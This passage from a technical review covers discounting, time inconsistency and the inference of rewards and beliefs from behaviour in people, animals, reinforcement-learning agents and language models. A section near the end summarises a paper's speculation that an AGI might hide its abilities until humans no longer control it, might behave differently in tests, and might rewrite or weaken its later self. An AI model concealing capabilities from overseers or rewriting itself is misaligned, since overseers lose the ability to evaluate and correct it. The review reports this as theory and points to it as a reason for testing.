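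The mathematics doesn't support the stronger view. Most active inference models keep preferences separate from predictions, so they have a counterpart to desire, whatever it is called. The rat's expectation that it will press the lever is also a special case, because the rat makes it true by pressing. If the rat believed that the lever produces food more often than it does, it would soon see evidence against that belief. Yon and colleagues suggest that newer models, which have separate predictions about states and about possible actions, could restore the distinction between belief and desire. They add that theorists have not used the models this way.

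### Apathy as weak reward or vague expectation

The two descriptions suggest different causes of apathy. In the usual account, apathetic people respond less to rewards or more to effort. The review *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* adds that they may learn too little from rewarding outcomes, or too much from the effort that actions require. In an active inference account, they have imprecise expectations about the results of their actions, so when an expectation conflicts with what they sense, they revise it instead of acting.

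These accounts are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. Suppose someone's preference prior for where a ball will land is a bell curve with variance σ², centred on a target. Its logarithm penalises a miss by the squared distance from the target, divided by 2σ². Doubling the variance therefore has the same effect on action as halving the reward.

In *Apathy Is Associated With Reduced Precision of Prior Beliefs About Action Outcomes*, Hezemans, Wolpe and Rowe (2020) looked for the expectation in perception instead. Their 47 healthy subjects pressed a sensor to send a ball across a screen towards a target. A near target required 35% of a subject's maximum force and a far one 65%. Accurate shots earned money in half of the blocks. On 320 of the 1,080 trials, the ball vanished soon after it set off, and the subjects marked where they thought it had stopped.

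If people combine what they sensed with an expectation of success, their estimates should lie between the true position and the target. The relative weight of the expectation is

w = σ²(evidence)/(σ²(evidence) + σ²(prior))

For example, if a ball stops 100 pixels beyond the target and the subject marks a point 60 pixels beyond the target, w is 0.4. Hezemans and colleagues found the predicted bias. The subjects' expectations were more precise than their performance justified and varied with effort and reward. People who scored higher on an apathy questionnaire had less precise expectations, after the researchers adjusted for how variable their shots were.

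This supports the active inference account, because weak reward by itself doesn't explain why apathetic people would judge their own shots differently. But the result is a correlation in a fairly small healthy sample, whose size Hezemans and colleagues chose to detect a moderate effect. The direction of cause is also unclear. Precision changed with the reward on offer, so caring less about reward might cause people to form vaguer expectations. The bias towards the target may also partly reflect a wish to have hit it, in which case the measure of belief partly measures desire.

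A later study, *Noradrenergic deficits contribute to apathy in Parkinson’s disease*, applied the same measure to patients and attributed part of their apathy to a loss of noradrenaline that makes expected outcomes less precise. Evidence on the reward account is also mixed. According to *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy*, two studies found that apathetic patients with Parkinson's disease were less sensitive to reward but moved towards rewarding targets as vigorously as other patients did, while another found that they moved less vigorously.

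## Inferring reward, belief and discounting from behaviour

Economists and computer scientists both try to work out what people want from what they do over time. Economists do so with models of *dynamic discrete choice*, and computer scientists call the task *inverse reinforcement learning*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields and describe their shared problem with a single equation:

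π = f(γ, r, p)

An observer who watches an agent for long enough can estimate its policy π. The policy depends on the agent's discount factor γ, its rewards r and its beliefs p about where each action leads. The inverse problem is to recover γ, r and p from π.

An observer who only wants to imitate the agent in familiar circumstances can skip this problem and copy π. Predicting behaviour in new circumstances is harder. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily and has rarely changed the tax, so past sales can't show what a lower tax would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what Danish drivers want from cars and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would raise revenue, cut emissions and leave most citizens better off. This prediction depends on the estimates of drivers' preferences being correct.

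The two fields interpret random behaviour differently. Economists assume that a person always takes the best option but is influenced by factors the observer can't see. Rawat and Rust show that if these factors follow the extreme value distribution, the person has the same choice probabilities as a planner with temperature λ. So behaviour that looks weakly motivated may only reflect factors the observer can't see.

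### Why behaviour does not determine reward

In the pizza and pasta problem, an observer can learn how often the woman orders pizza after pizza and how often she orders it after pasta. These two frequencies depend on nine unknowns: one discount factor, four rewards (one for each order after each dish) and four transition probabilities. Even if the observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, the two frequencies can't determine the four rewards.

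Different accounts of what a person finds rewarding can predict the same behaviour until his circumstances change. Suppose a man can apply for a one-year job. Applying costs him 1, he has a 50% chance of success, and the job would be worth 10 to him next year. With γ = 0.9, applying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, and staying at home is worth 0. An observer who sees him apply could equally conclude that he enjoys applying, with a reward of 3.5, and places no value on the job. If his chance of success falls to 5%, applying is worth −0.55 and he will probably stay at home, but an observer who thinks he applies for enjoyment will still expect him to apply.

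This is a case of *reward shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed in 1999. Pick any number h(s) for each state and change the rewards to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The agent now gets h(s′) in advance, discounted by one step, and pays it back when it arrives. The two cancel, which leaves only −h(s). That term is the same for every action in state s, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. In the example, h is 10 for having the job and 0 otherwise.

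Ng and colleagues attached the extra reward to outcomes. In their version, the man gets 9 when he is hired and nothing if he is rejected. An observer who used this version would correctly predict that he stops applying when his chances fall. The mistake comes from averaging the 9 over his earlier chances of being hired and treating the result as a liking for applying.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much behaviour leaves undetermined about an agent's rewards. The result applies to exponential discounters that act with some randomness, and assumes that the observer knows everything except the rewards. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. Behaviour therefore leaves one number undetermined per state, the value of being in that state.

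Setting all these values to zero gives the reward λ ln π(a|s), which means that the agent likes each action for its own sake and prefers the actions it takes more often. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behaviour perfectly. It is a poor guide to anything else, because it implies that the job applicant never thinks about the future. The behaviour of agents that never act at random reveals even less about their reward, because a constant reward makes every action optimal and so fits whatever they do.

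### Fixing one part to find another

Economists usually get round the problem by assuming values for some of the unknowns. If they know the discount factor and the transition probabilities, the data leave one number per state undetermined, so knowing the reward of one action in each state is enough to infer the other rewards. Rawat and Rust call that action an anchor action. For instance, one model of people who read serial fiction assumes that giving up on a story always has a reward of zero.

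The anchor has to be right, though, and a wrong one fits the behaviour just as well. An economist who assumed the job itself had zero reward would match the applicant's behaviour perfectly but still predict wrongly about the 5% chance.

The usual assumption about beliefs is *rational expectations*, which means that people's probabilities match the true ones. An analyst can then estimate p from what happens after each action. But this assumption rules out mistaken beliefs, so if the applicant overrates his chances, the analyst will attribute his optimism to his tastes.

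Sometimes an analyst can fix the reward and solve for the belief. Axel Anderson and colleagues did this with professional tennis players. The state is the score within a game, and the action is the direction of the serve. The analyst can reasonably assume that a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and then infer from the choice of direction how the server believes direction affects the chance of winning. This also requires assumptions about the form of those beliefs. If a player avoided some serves to spare a sore shoulder, the analyst would wrongly infer that the player believed those serves lose points.

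### Inferring several causes at once

When no part is known for certain, one can put probabilities on all of them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, do this for an agent that walks around a small grid of streets to find a place to eat. Their model works in four steps:

1. The agent chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(α × expected utility), where α is the reciprocal of the temperature.
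2. It discounts hyperbolically, with parameter k, and is either naive or sophisticated.
3. It may be unsure which places are open, and it updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule when it sees them.
4. The observer considers every combination of utilities, initial beliefs, k, α and type of agent (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). It multiplies the prior probability of each combination by the probability that such an agent would have made the observed moves.

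The priors are uniform within fixed limits, and the computer goes through a grid of possible values. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and a second one step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at first but regrettable afterwards.

Alice, one of the agents, sets off by the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but she passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. This is odd whichever place she prefers, because another branch of the donut shop was closer to where she started. Beth, another agent, reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

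Temptation can explain both walks, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 10 on arrival and −4 a step later, and the café is worth 7.5 on arrival and another 7.5 a step later.

| Option | Steps from the start | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First donut shop | 4 | 1.33 | |
| Second donut shop | 5 | 1.10 | 3.67 |
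| Café, short route | 7 | 1.77 | 3.38 |
| Café, long route | 9 | 1.43 | |

A naive agent picks the short route to the café and then gives in and eats donuts, as Alice did. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the long route, as Beth did.

An observer can use the same numbers to infer preferences from behaviour. With everything else fixed and no randomness, Alice's walk makes sense only if each of the café's two utilities is between about 5.6 and 8.1. Below that range she would have gone straight to the first donut shop, and above it she would have walked past the second. For Beth, the range is about 7.0 to 8.1. Using the model of Evans and colleagues, an observer would similarly infer that Alice either acts very randomly or is naive and values the café more than donuts, but not much more.

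### The noodle shop that may be closed

Beth's route has another possible explanation. Suppose it passes a noodle shop that is closed today, and the observer doesn't know whether Beth knew it was closed. She may have wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café.

In this explanation, inferences about Beth's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If she was nearly sure that the shop was open, her route is most probable if she likes noodles a lot. If she thought it was closed, her route is equally probable however much she likes noodles, so it gives no evidence about her taste for them. The model assigns a probability to each combination of belief and preference, which is sensible when only one walk is available.

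In another example, an agent takes three walks, ending twice at the donut shop and once, by the long route, at the café. A model without time inconsistency implies that the agent prefers donuts and that the detour is noise. The model of Evans and colleagues instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. This probability rises if the observer initially considers very random behaviour less likely.

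Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of people. In one experiment, 120 subjects first saw two walks that suggested a preference for the café, and were told that the agent knew the neighbourhood. They then rated several explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. The explanations they rated highest were giving in to temptation and avoiding it.

In another experiment, 31 subjects explained Alice's walk and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, given no background information. The subjects and the model agreed on the three leading types of explanation. Both favoured mistaken beliefs and plain preferences (Alice may not have known about the closer donut shop, or may have liked the second one better) over time inconsistency. Based on the ranges above, this may be because temptation explains these walks only if the utilities fall within a narrow range, while the other explanations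 allow many more values.

The evidence from the three walks is weaker. Of 50 subjects, 54% thought that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but an even split is within their seven-point margin of error. The usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers would be about 14 points.

Alice is also fictional, so she has no true preferences against which to check the inferences. Agreement between the model and the subjects shows that the model's inferences about temptation are much like people's. Showing that either is right would require agents with known preferences, and Evans and colleagues want a better standard than human judgement. Their results also depend a good deal on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that discounting is hyperbolic and that better options are more likely to be chosen, and when explanations fit the behaviour equally well, its priors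 determine which is rated more probable.

### What unlimited data on an inconsistent agent would show

Skalse and Abate ask what remains uncertain when the observer has unlimited data and knows the discount function, the temperature and the transition probabilities. Their results on this question apply to episodic problems, which must end within a fixed number of steps.

Write Q(s, a) for the value that a naive or sophisticated agent gives to action a in state s. Both kinds of agent choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/λ). Adding the same number to every Q in a state multiplies all these weights by the same factor and so leaves the probabilities unchanged. No other change does. Two reward functions therefore produce the same behaviour if and only if

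Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

for some function Φ of the state.

The observer can thus recover only the differences in value between the actions available in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that every choice of Φ corresponds to some reward function, which one can build by working backwards from the end of the problem. They call the two versions naive and sophisticated potential shaping. Unlike ordinary shaping, neither has a simple formula, because non-exponential discounting has no general Bellman recursion.

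The exact answer for resolute agents is still open. Their Q-values depend on how much time has passed, but the reward function can't, so some choices of Φ may have no matching reward function.

This ambiguity matters when someone uses the inferred rewards with another discount function. An adviser might watch a person who discounts hyperbolically, infer her rewards, and then plan for her with exponential discounting to correct for her present bias. Suppose her weights are 1/(1 + t), she chooses between a reward now and one in four steps with λ = 1, and the adviser plans with γ = 0.8.

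| Possible rewards | Hyperbolic values | Chance that she takes the immediate reward | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 now, 5 later | 3 and 1 | 0.88 | 3 and 2.05 |
| 5 now, 15 later | 5 and 3 | 0.88 | 5 and 6.14 |

The second row adds 2 to the immediate reward and 2/d(4) = 10 to the later one. By her own weights, both additions are worth 2, so the two rows produce identical behaviour. But the adviser should take the immediate reward in the first row and wait in the second.

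Skalse and Abate use this construction to prove a general result about any two discount functions that differ at a delay that could matter in a problem with the given number of states. There is an episodic environment in which, for every reward function, another one produces the same behaviour under the first discount function and different behaviour under the second. If the agent's own discounting isn't exponential, the two reward functions can also have different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

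Such environments may not be rare, because a broader theorem covers every episodic environment in which the agent's choice can affect the chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state. But this theorem also requires the discount functions to have different first-step ratios d(1)/d(0). Hyperbolic weights with k = 0.5 have a ratio of 2/3, so the theorem applies if the adviser plans with γ = 0.8 but not if she plans with γ = 2/3. In the second case, only the narrower result shows that some environments cause trouble.

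The proof picks a state that the agent can make more or less likely, adds x to the reward for entering it and subtracts x/d(1) from the reward for leaving it. Under the agent's discounting these changes cancel, whereas under another first-step ratio they don't. (Skalse and Abate state the theorem for resolute agents as well. For them the changes generally cancel only if the choice comes at the very start, so the printed argument seems incomplete in that case.)

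Both theorems also apply when the agent and the adviser discount exponentially at different rates. The problem therefore comes from changing the discount function, and hyperbolic discounting matters because it gives people a reason to change it.

### Whether simplicity can separate wants from mistakes

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split behaviour into a reward function and a *planner*, the procedure, rational or not, that turns rewards into actions. The observer must then infer which pair of planner and reward function produced a given policy.

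Too many pairs of what Alice wants and how she chooses fit her behaviour. She may be perfectly rational and want to make exactly the moves she made. She may want nothing and walk by reflex. She may be perfectly anti-rational, always choosing what is worst by her own standards, and so want the opposite of what a rational Alice would want. Watching her in more neighbourhoods doesn't help, since each of these explanations can be extended to cover whatever she does there.

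Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't rule out the three strange ones. The complexity of a pair here is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits the policy produces the policy, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest such pair. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the policy into any of the three strange pairs, so all three are about as simple as any explanation can be. The pair that most people would consider correct may well be more complex, because it contains information about Alice's biases that her policy alone does not.

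One objection from critics is that the proof shows only that the strange pairs are within a fixed amount of the simplest pair's complexity, not that they are simpler than the correct pair, and a small difference might be enough to decide between them. This is true, but the observer would then have to rely on details such as the choice of programming language.

Another objection is that the same argument would also count against relying on simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. One could describe the history of the universe with trivial laws and a very detailed list of events. The comparison is only partly helpful, because physicists can accept any laws that predict correctly, whereas someone who wants to help Alice needs to know whether she likes donuts. The rational and anti-rational accounts predict the same behaviour but imply opposite answers to that question.

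A more promising reply is to look inside the agent as well as at its behaviour, since the simplest account of Alice's brain might contain something that works like a preference. Armstrong has answered in later essays that even a complete description of a brain doesn't identify which parts are preferences and which are errors. Someone has to decide, and Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions. They accept that people make these assumptions all the time when judging what others want, and largely agree with each other. The subjects who explained Alice's walk by temptation were making such an assumption.

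In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tested whether a machine could learn an agent's planner instead of being given it. They still had to assume either that the agent was close to rational or that they knew its rewards in some tasks. In their simulations, learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But they had to replace exact planning with an approximation that a neural network could learn, and this lost more accuracy than learning the planner gained. They recommended combining learning with some built-in knowledge of human biases.

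### Watching the agent under different conditions

Cao and colleagues show that, if the planner is known, observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines its rewards up to a constant.

The job applicant example shows why. Let a be his reward for applying and b the value of the job, with staying at home worth 0. His behaviour at a 50% chance of success reveals that a + 0.45b = 3.5. If an observer also sees him at a 10% chance, his behaviour reveals that a + 0.09b = −0.1. Only a = −1 and b = 10 satisfy both equations. Observing him at the original 50% chance, but with γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, would give a + 0.25b = 1.5, which yields the same values when combined with the first equation.

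This method assumes that the rewards stay the same while the conditions change, that the agent discounts exponentially and knows the new odds, and that the observer knows the temperature. Experimenters can change the odds but can't easily change a person's discount factor. They could compare people who plan over different horizons, as Yao and colleagues did in a 2024 study, according to Rawat and Rust, but those people would need to have the same rewards.

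Another approach restricts what rewards can depend on. Fu and colleagues proved in 2018 that their learning method recovers rewards up to a constant if the dynamics are deterministic and rewards depend only on the state. They trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. A method that copied the original behaviour failed completely, but the ant learned a new way to crawl when it used the reward their method had recovered. Few economic problems meet these conditions. The job applicant's problem doesn't, because his reward depends on what he does.

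Some predictions don't require any of this. If the government charges a fee for job applications, and the observer knows how much the fee matters to the applicant, the fee lowers the value of applying by the same amount under the true account and the mistaken one. Shaping does not affect predictions about a known addition to the rewards, as long as the odds and the discounting stay the same. Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues that identifies further questions of this kind.

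### Asking about beliefs and comparing clips

An observer can also ask people what they believe. Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that economists should collect people's own probabilities instead of assuming rational expectations. If Beth says she was 90% sure the noodle shop was open, her detour becomes evidence that she likes noodles. This assumes that people report their beliefs honestly and act on what they report. Asking also reveals only p, so the ambiguity from reward shaping remains even when the observer knows the agent's beliefs exactly.

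Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, ask people to compare short clips of behaviour instead. Developers often train artificial agents on such comparisons. People judge a clip partly by what will happen next, but developers usually assume that they judge it only by the total reward within it. In one example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step has a reward of −1. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps towards the treasure. The single step has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would choose the two steps.

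A person may prefer the step to the left because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left comes back on the right. An artificial agent that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes that the person knows it too, will conclude that there is something valuable on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T)

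where V(s_T) is how well the person expects things to go after the clip's last state. Nothing requires this expectation to be correct. The mistake about the grid becomes part of V, and the reward function r stays free of it.

They prove that this works under two assumptions. First, the person's preferences over entire futures must follow from some reward function, in the limit where later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Second, she must judge each clip by the future she imagines following it, and the long-run pattern of that imagined future must not depend on the clip's last state. Some r and V then reproduce all her comparisons, and in any such pair, r correctly ranks entire futures.

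Comparisons of clips can reveal more than behaviour because the clips can begin in different states. Shaping the reward with a function h, and changing V to match, alters a clip's score by −h(s₀), where s₀ is the clip's first state. This term cancels when an agent chooses what to do next, because the futures it compares all begin in the same state. It doesn't cancel when clips begin in different states, so the method relies on people being able to judge situations that they could never choose between in practice.

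Marklund and Van Roy tested their method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the grid wrapped around. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step clips to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when expectations about the future had more influence on the choices, and faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels. The simulated people chose by the same formula that the method assumes, so the test shows that the method can separate reward from belief when people choose by that formula, but not that real people do.

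The method also does not account for time preference. The bootstrapped return adds up the rewards within a clip without discounting them, so if a person gives more weight to a clip's first steps, the method may infer a difference in reward from what is only her impatience.

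## Consequences for designing and testing artificial agents

The designer of an artificial agent can choose its discount function, but exponential weights alone don't make it time-consistent. Many robots and game-playing programs plan a fixed number of steps ahead, act, and then plan again. This amounts to constant-horizon discounting and can make an agent wait forever for a growing reward. Engineers often add an estimate of the value of rewards beyond the planning window. If this estimate is exactly right for an exponential discounter, the short plan agrees with the full one and the agent keeps to its plans.

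A designer may choose a non-exponential objective, for example to match data on people. This makes the agent time-inconsistent if it always measures delays from the current moment. An agent can also be time-inconsistent if it pursues several objectives with different exponential discount rates.

### Work, play and two discount rates

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play at every step. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

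| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

A naive agent plans to play once and then work. At the next step it makes the same plan again, so it always plays and ends up with the worst total in the table.

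Foresight may not stop an agent from always playing. If later choices don't depend on earlier ones, playing now is better than working now by 0.2, whatever happens later. A sophisticated agent could instead adopt the policy "play once, then work, but play forever after any lapse". At each later step, working is worth 3 and lapsing is worth 1, so the agent never wants to deviate. But always playing is also an equilibrium, and the agent needs some reason to settle on the better policy.

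Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. He requires the combined agent to rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, to rank tomorrow's options today the same way it will tomorrow, and to be indifferent between prospects that are equally good by every objective. If the objectives can have any discount rates and each affects the combined preference, no combined preference that ignores history meets these conditions, except in trivial cases.

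To see why, suppose two futures differ only in their value for work. The combined agent's preference between them then comes entirely from work, so moving both one step further away multiplies the difference in value by 0.9. If they differ only in their value for play, the same move multiplies the difference by 0.5. But a consistent agent applies a single discount factor to the value of the future at each step, and that factor can't be both 0.9 and 0.5.

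Pitis solves this by letting the weight of each objective change. After every step, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor and divides the result by a common factor. If the common factor is 0.9, work keeps its weight of 1 while the weight of play falls to 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. Playing at the second step is then worth 0.28 and working 0.30, so the agent works from then on and gets the full 3.20.

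Each objective has dated discounting, and the agent is resolute. The reward for play now depends on history, but the agent needs to store just one extra number per objective. If the discount factors are fixed, it only has to know how many steps have passed.

When an agent combines objectives with different discount factors, the one with the highest factor gradually dominates. If a household robot serves Alice, whose discount factor is 0.95, and Bob, whose factor is 0.9, Bob's weight relative to Alice's halves about every 13 steps. Pitis considers it wrong for the agent's preferences at the first step to determine its choices forever, so he proposes *historical discounting*, in which the agent mixes its inherited weights with fresh ones in proportions η and 1 − η.

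He tests this on an agent that at first prefers constant play but, over ten steps, comes to prefer playing once every ten steps. With η = 1, it plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by its original preferences. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.198. The difference is small because the original preferences give so little weight to anything more than 50 steps away.

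The result doesn't apply if the designer imposes one discount rate on all the objectives. It also assumes that everyone the agent serves has the same beliefs about what its actions will lead to, but Alice and Bob may disagree about this.

### Learning algorithms for other discount functions

Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman recursion and so on exponential discounting. Fedus and colleagues got round this in 2019 by building a hyperbola out of exponentials:

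1/(1 + kt) = ∫ γ^(kt) dγ

where the integral runs over γ from 0 to 1. One neural network estimates values for many discount factors at once, and a weighted sum of these estimates approximates the hyperbolic value. They also found that learning about many horizons was useful training in itself, which often improved a strong program for playing Atari games.

The identity holds for any fixed policy, so the type of agent depends on which later actions the estimates are based on. If they are all based on the actions the agent will later choose using the weighted sum, the agent is sophisticated. In ordinary Q-learning, however, each estimate is based on the actions that are best for its own discount factor. In the gym example, estimates with γ above 0.53 would be based on the agent exercising after it buys a membership, and the rest on it going home. Averaging them gives a value of 1.76 for buying,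 although the best possible plan is worth only 1. After buying, the agent values exercising at −1 and goes home, as a naive agent would.

Schultheis and colleagues work in continuous time and derive an equation that, in the notation used here, is

h(t) · V(s, t) = max over actions of [r(s, a) + expected rate of change of V]

where h(t) is the hazard rate. The value depends on the time t since the start as well as on the state, and the agent discounts by the probability of surviving from t onwards. It is therefore resolute. They train a neural network to satisfy the equation at sampled points, and also show in simulations how to infer properties of a discount function from behaviour.

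*Delayed Geometric Discounts* (Jarboui and Akakzia, 2022) uses weights that can rise before they fall. In the simplest case, with two discount factors of 0.9, the weight at delay t is (t + 1) × 0.9^t. The first three weights are 1, 1.8 and 2.43, and the peak is at delays of eight and nine steps. These weights are meant to help agents solve mazes in which a reward of 0.9 distracts them from a reward of 1 elsewhere.

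They propose two algorithms. One repeatedly evaluates a policy that depends only on the current state, then raises the probability of actions with higher values under that policy. If it converges, the agent is approximately sophisticated, apart from a bonus for varied actions. But the updates may not improve the policy and can cycle without converging. In the mazes, moderate delays gave better results than exponential discounting, but long ones made learning unreliable.

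The other algorithm plans the first H steps, adjusting the weights as time passes, and then switches to ordinary exponential discounting. The agent is resolute for those H steps. The switch does little harm if H is large, because the adjusted weights gradually approach exponential discounting at the largest of the discount factors. This algorithm didn't depend on a lucky starting policy, and a finite H was enough to reach the best performance. An agent that restarted the H-step plan after every action would be naive.

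### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

Animals may also estimate values over many horizons at once. Dopamine neurons signal differences between expected and received reward. In a 2025 *Nature* article, *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Paul Masset and colleagues recorded from these neurons in mice and found that they discounted delayed rewards at different rates. A neuron's discount rate in one task correlated with its rate in another, which suggests that the rate is a property of the cell. The same year, Margarida Sousa and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons also differ in how they respond to the size and timing of rewards.

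A weighted sum of neural signals with different discount rates could produce hyperbolic discounting, as in the method of Fedus and colleagues. But an animal with many discount rates need not be inconsistent over time. Its brain could use them to work out when a reward will arrive, or adjust their weights as time passes. Recordings of individual neurons don't show which of these it does.

### Binding or rewriting a later self

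*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers how an artificial general intelligence, a program with broad abilities at or above human level, would deal with its own changing preferences. Suppose it multiplies the value of a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t), and on Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. If it foresees this change, it has a reason on Monday to give up as much as 2 to prevent it.

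The agent could bind its later self by removing options. Miller and Yampolskiy add that it could reduce its later self's intelligence, resources or information, so that the later self finds it safer to follow the old plan. It could also change its discount function to

1/(1 + t + m)

where m is the time since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the rewards are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/3 = 10, and the agent waits. A sophisticated agent that can rewrite itself therefore has a reason to become resolute. Rewriting is also more stable than binding, because a bound agent would still prefer the 16 on Tuesday and pay up to 1 to get free.

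Stephen Omohundro expects advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from change. A time-inconsistent agent may be an exception, because it may want to change its discounting to serve its present goals.

The weakest step is the claim that a utility function that emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be inconsistent, because most discount functions are. Most are inconsistent only under sliding discounting, and an agent that cares about finishing a job by Friday has a dated goal instead. Even if most mathematically possible functions are inconsistent, training may not be equally likely to produce each possible function.

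Miller and Yampolskiy also argue that, by definition, an agent can't be content with a later choice that its present utility function ranks lower. This establishes what the agent would prefer, but it will act on that preference only if it foresees the change.

They list six reasons why even an agent with foresight might not rewrite itself, at least at first. Its creators may have made this impossible, it may dislike being changed, or it may have other ways to bind itself. It may be hiding its abilities until humans no longer control it, or it may be too busy acquiring resources. Finally, it may lack a reliable measure of m, because time passes at different rates for fast-moving objects and near black holes. More ordinary events, such as pausing a program or restoring it from a backup, could cause the same problem.

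An agent that is hiding its abilities could make time-inconsistent choices in tests, even though it would become consistent once it was free to rewrite itself. This argument is purely theoretical, but it suggests testing whether an agent will give something up to restrict its own later choices.

### Fine-tuning as inference

Developers often *fine-tune* a language model, or train it further, by rewarding good replies and penalising departures from the original model. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from the original model, the best new policy is

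new probability of a reply ∝ original probability × exp(reward/λ)

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley pointed out in 2022 that this is Bayesian inference, with the original model as the prior. The formula is the same as the one for the three paths. When the model only writes text, each new word has one known effect, so the formula doesn't make the model overconfident about luck. If the model uses tools with random results, the penalty must apply only to the model's own choices so that the odds of those results stay fixed.

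Suppose fine-tuning raises the rate at which a model recommends waiting for a larger payment from 30% to 90%. The log-odds rise from −0.85 to 2.20, so if training found the best policy, the reward for recommending the wait was about 3.04λ higher than the reward for not recommending it. Comparing the two models therefore gives the difference in reward between replies to the same prompt, as a multiple of λ, but not between replies to different prompts, because each prompt has its own normalising constant.

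We also can't infer the fine-tuned model's goals from the calculation. A model that recommended waiting 90% of the time before any fine-tuning would behave the same on this prompt. The reward is part of the training process, and the model may have learned to value later rewards, to give answers that trainers approve of, or to imitate patient people. These possibilities may lead to different behaviour only in new situations, such as when the model has to give up something useful for its own task.

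The same ambiguity affects attempts to read preferences from a model's internal scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that language models choose each word fragment with a probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), which is also a standard economic formula for random choice. They treat the scores as utilities and find that all twelve models they tested are risk-averse. But after fine-tuning, a difference in scores combines the effect of reward with the original model's tendency, which may reflect how often people write such answers.

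Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned a model to have particular attitudes to risk, and its choices between portfolios matched the targets closely. A designer might install a discount function in the same way. A close match on test questions would show that the model applies the function to similar questions, but it might not apply it when planning a long task.

### What studies of language models have measured

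Most studies of time preference in language models ask about money and fit a curve to the answers. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested delays from one month to 50 years and found every model more impatient than people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now, then fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these estimates. A hyperbola closely matched GPT-4o's answers, and it generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones.

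This experiment tests only the shape of discounting. All the questions compare the present with a later date, so an agent with dated discounting could produce even a perfect hyperbola. *Utility Engineering* therefore doesn't show that larger models are less time-consistent.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) examines how far prompts can shift a model's time preference. In one exchange in the paper, a model prefers 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switches to the 20 cents when the earlier sum falls to 16. If it values money in proportion to the amount, a cent in week 4 is worth between 80% and 85% as much to it as a cent in week 1. One interval isn't enough to determine the shape of its discount function, let alone whether its preferences are consistent over time. The model explained its choice by describing what humans tend to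 prefer, so it may have been repeating what it had learned about people.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) used a question based on an example of hyperbolic discounting in the review by Frederick and colleagues. They asked each model the question 100 times. GPT-4 always gave the answers they classify as rational, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro always gave the typical human ones, and Llama 3 70B gave the human ones 93% of the time. These models were already old when the study appeared. The question tests stationarity, not time consistency. Repeating one prompt shows how much a model's answers vary, but not whether they depend on the wording.

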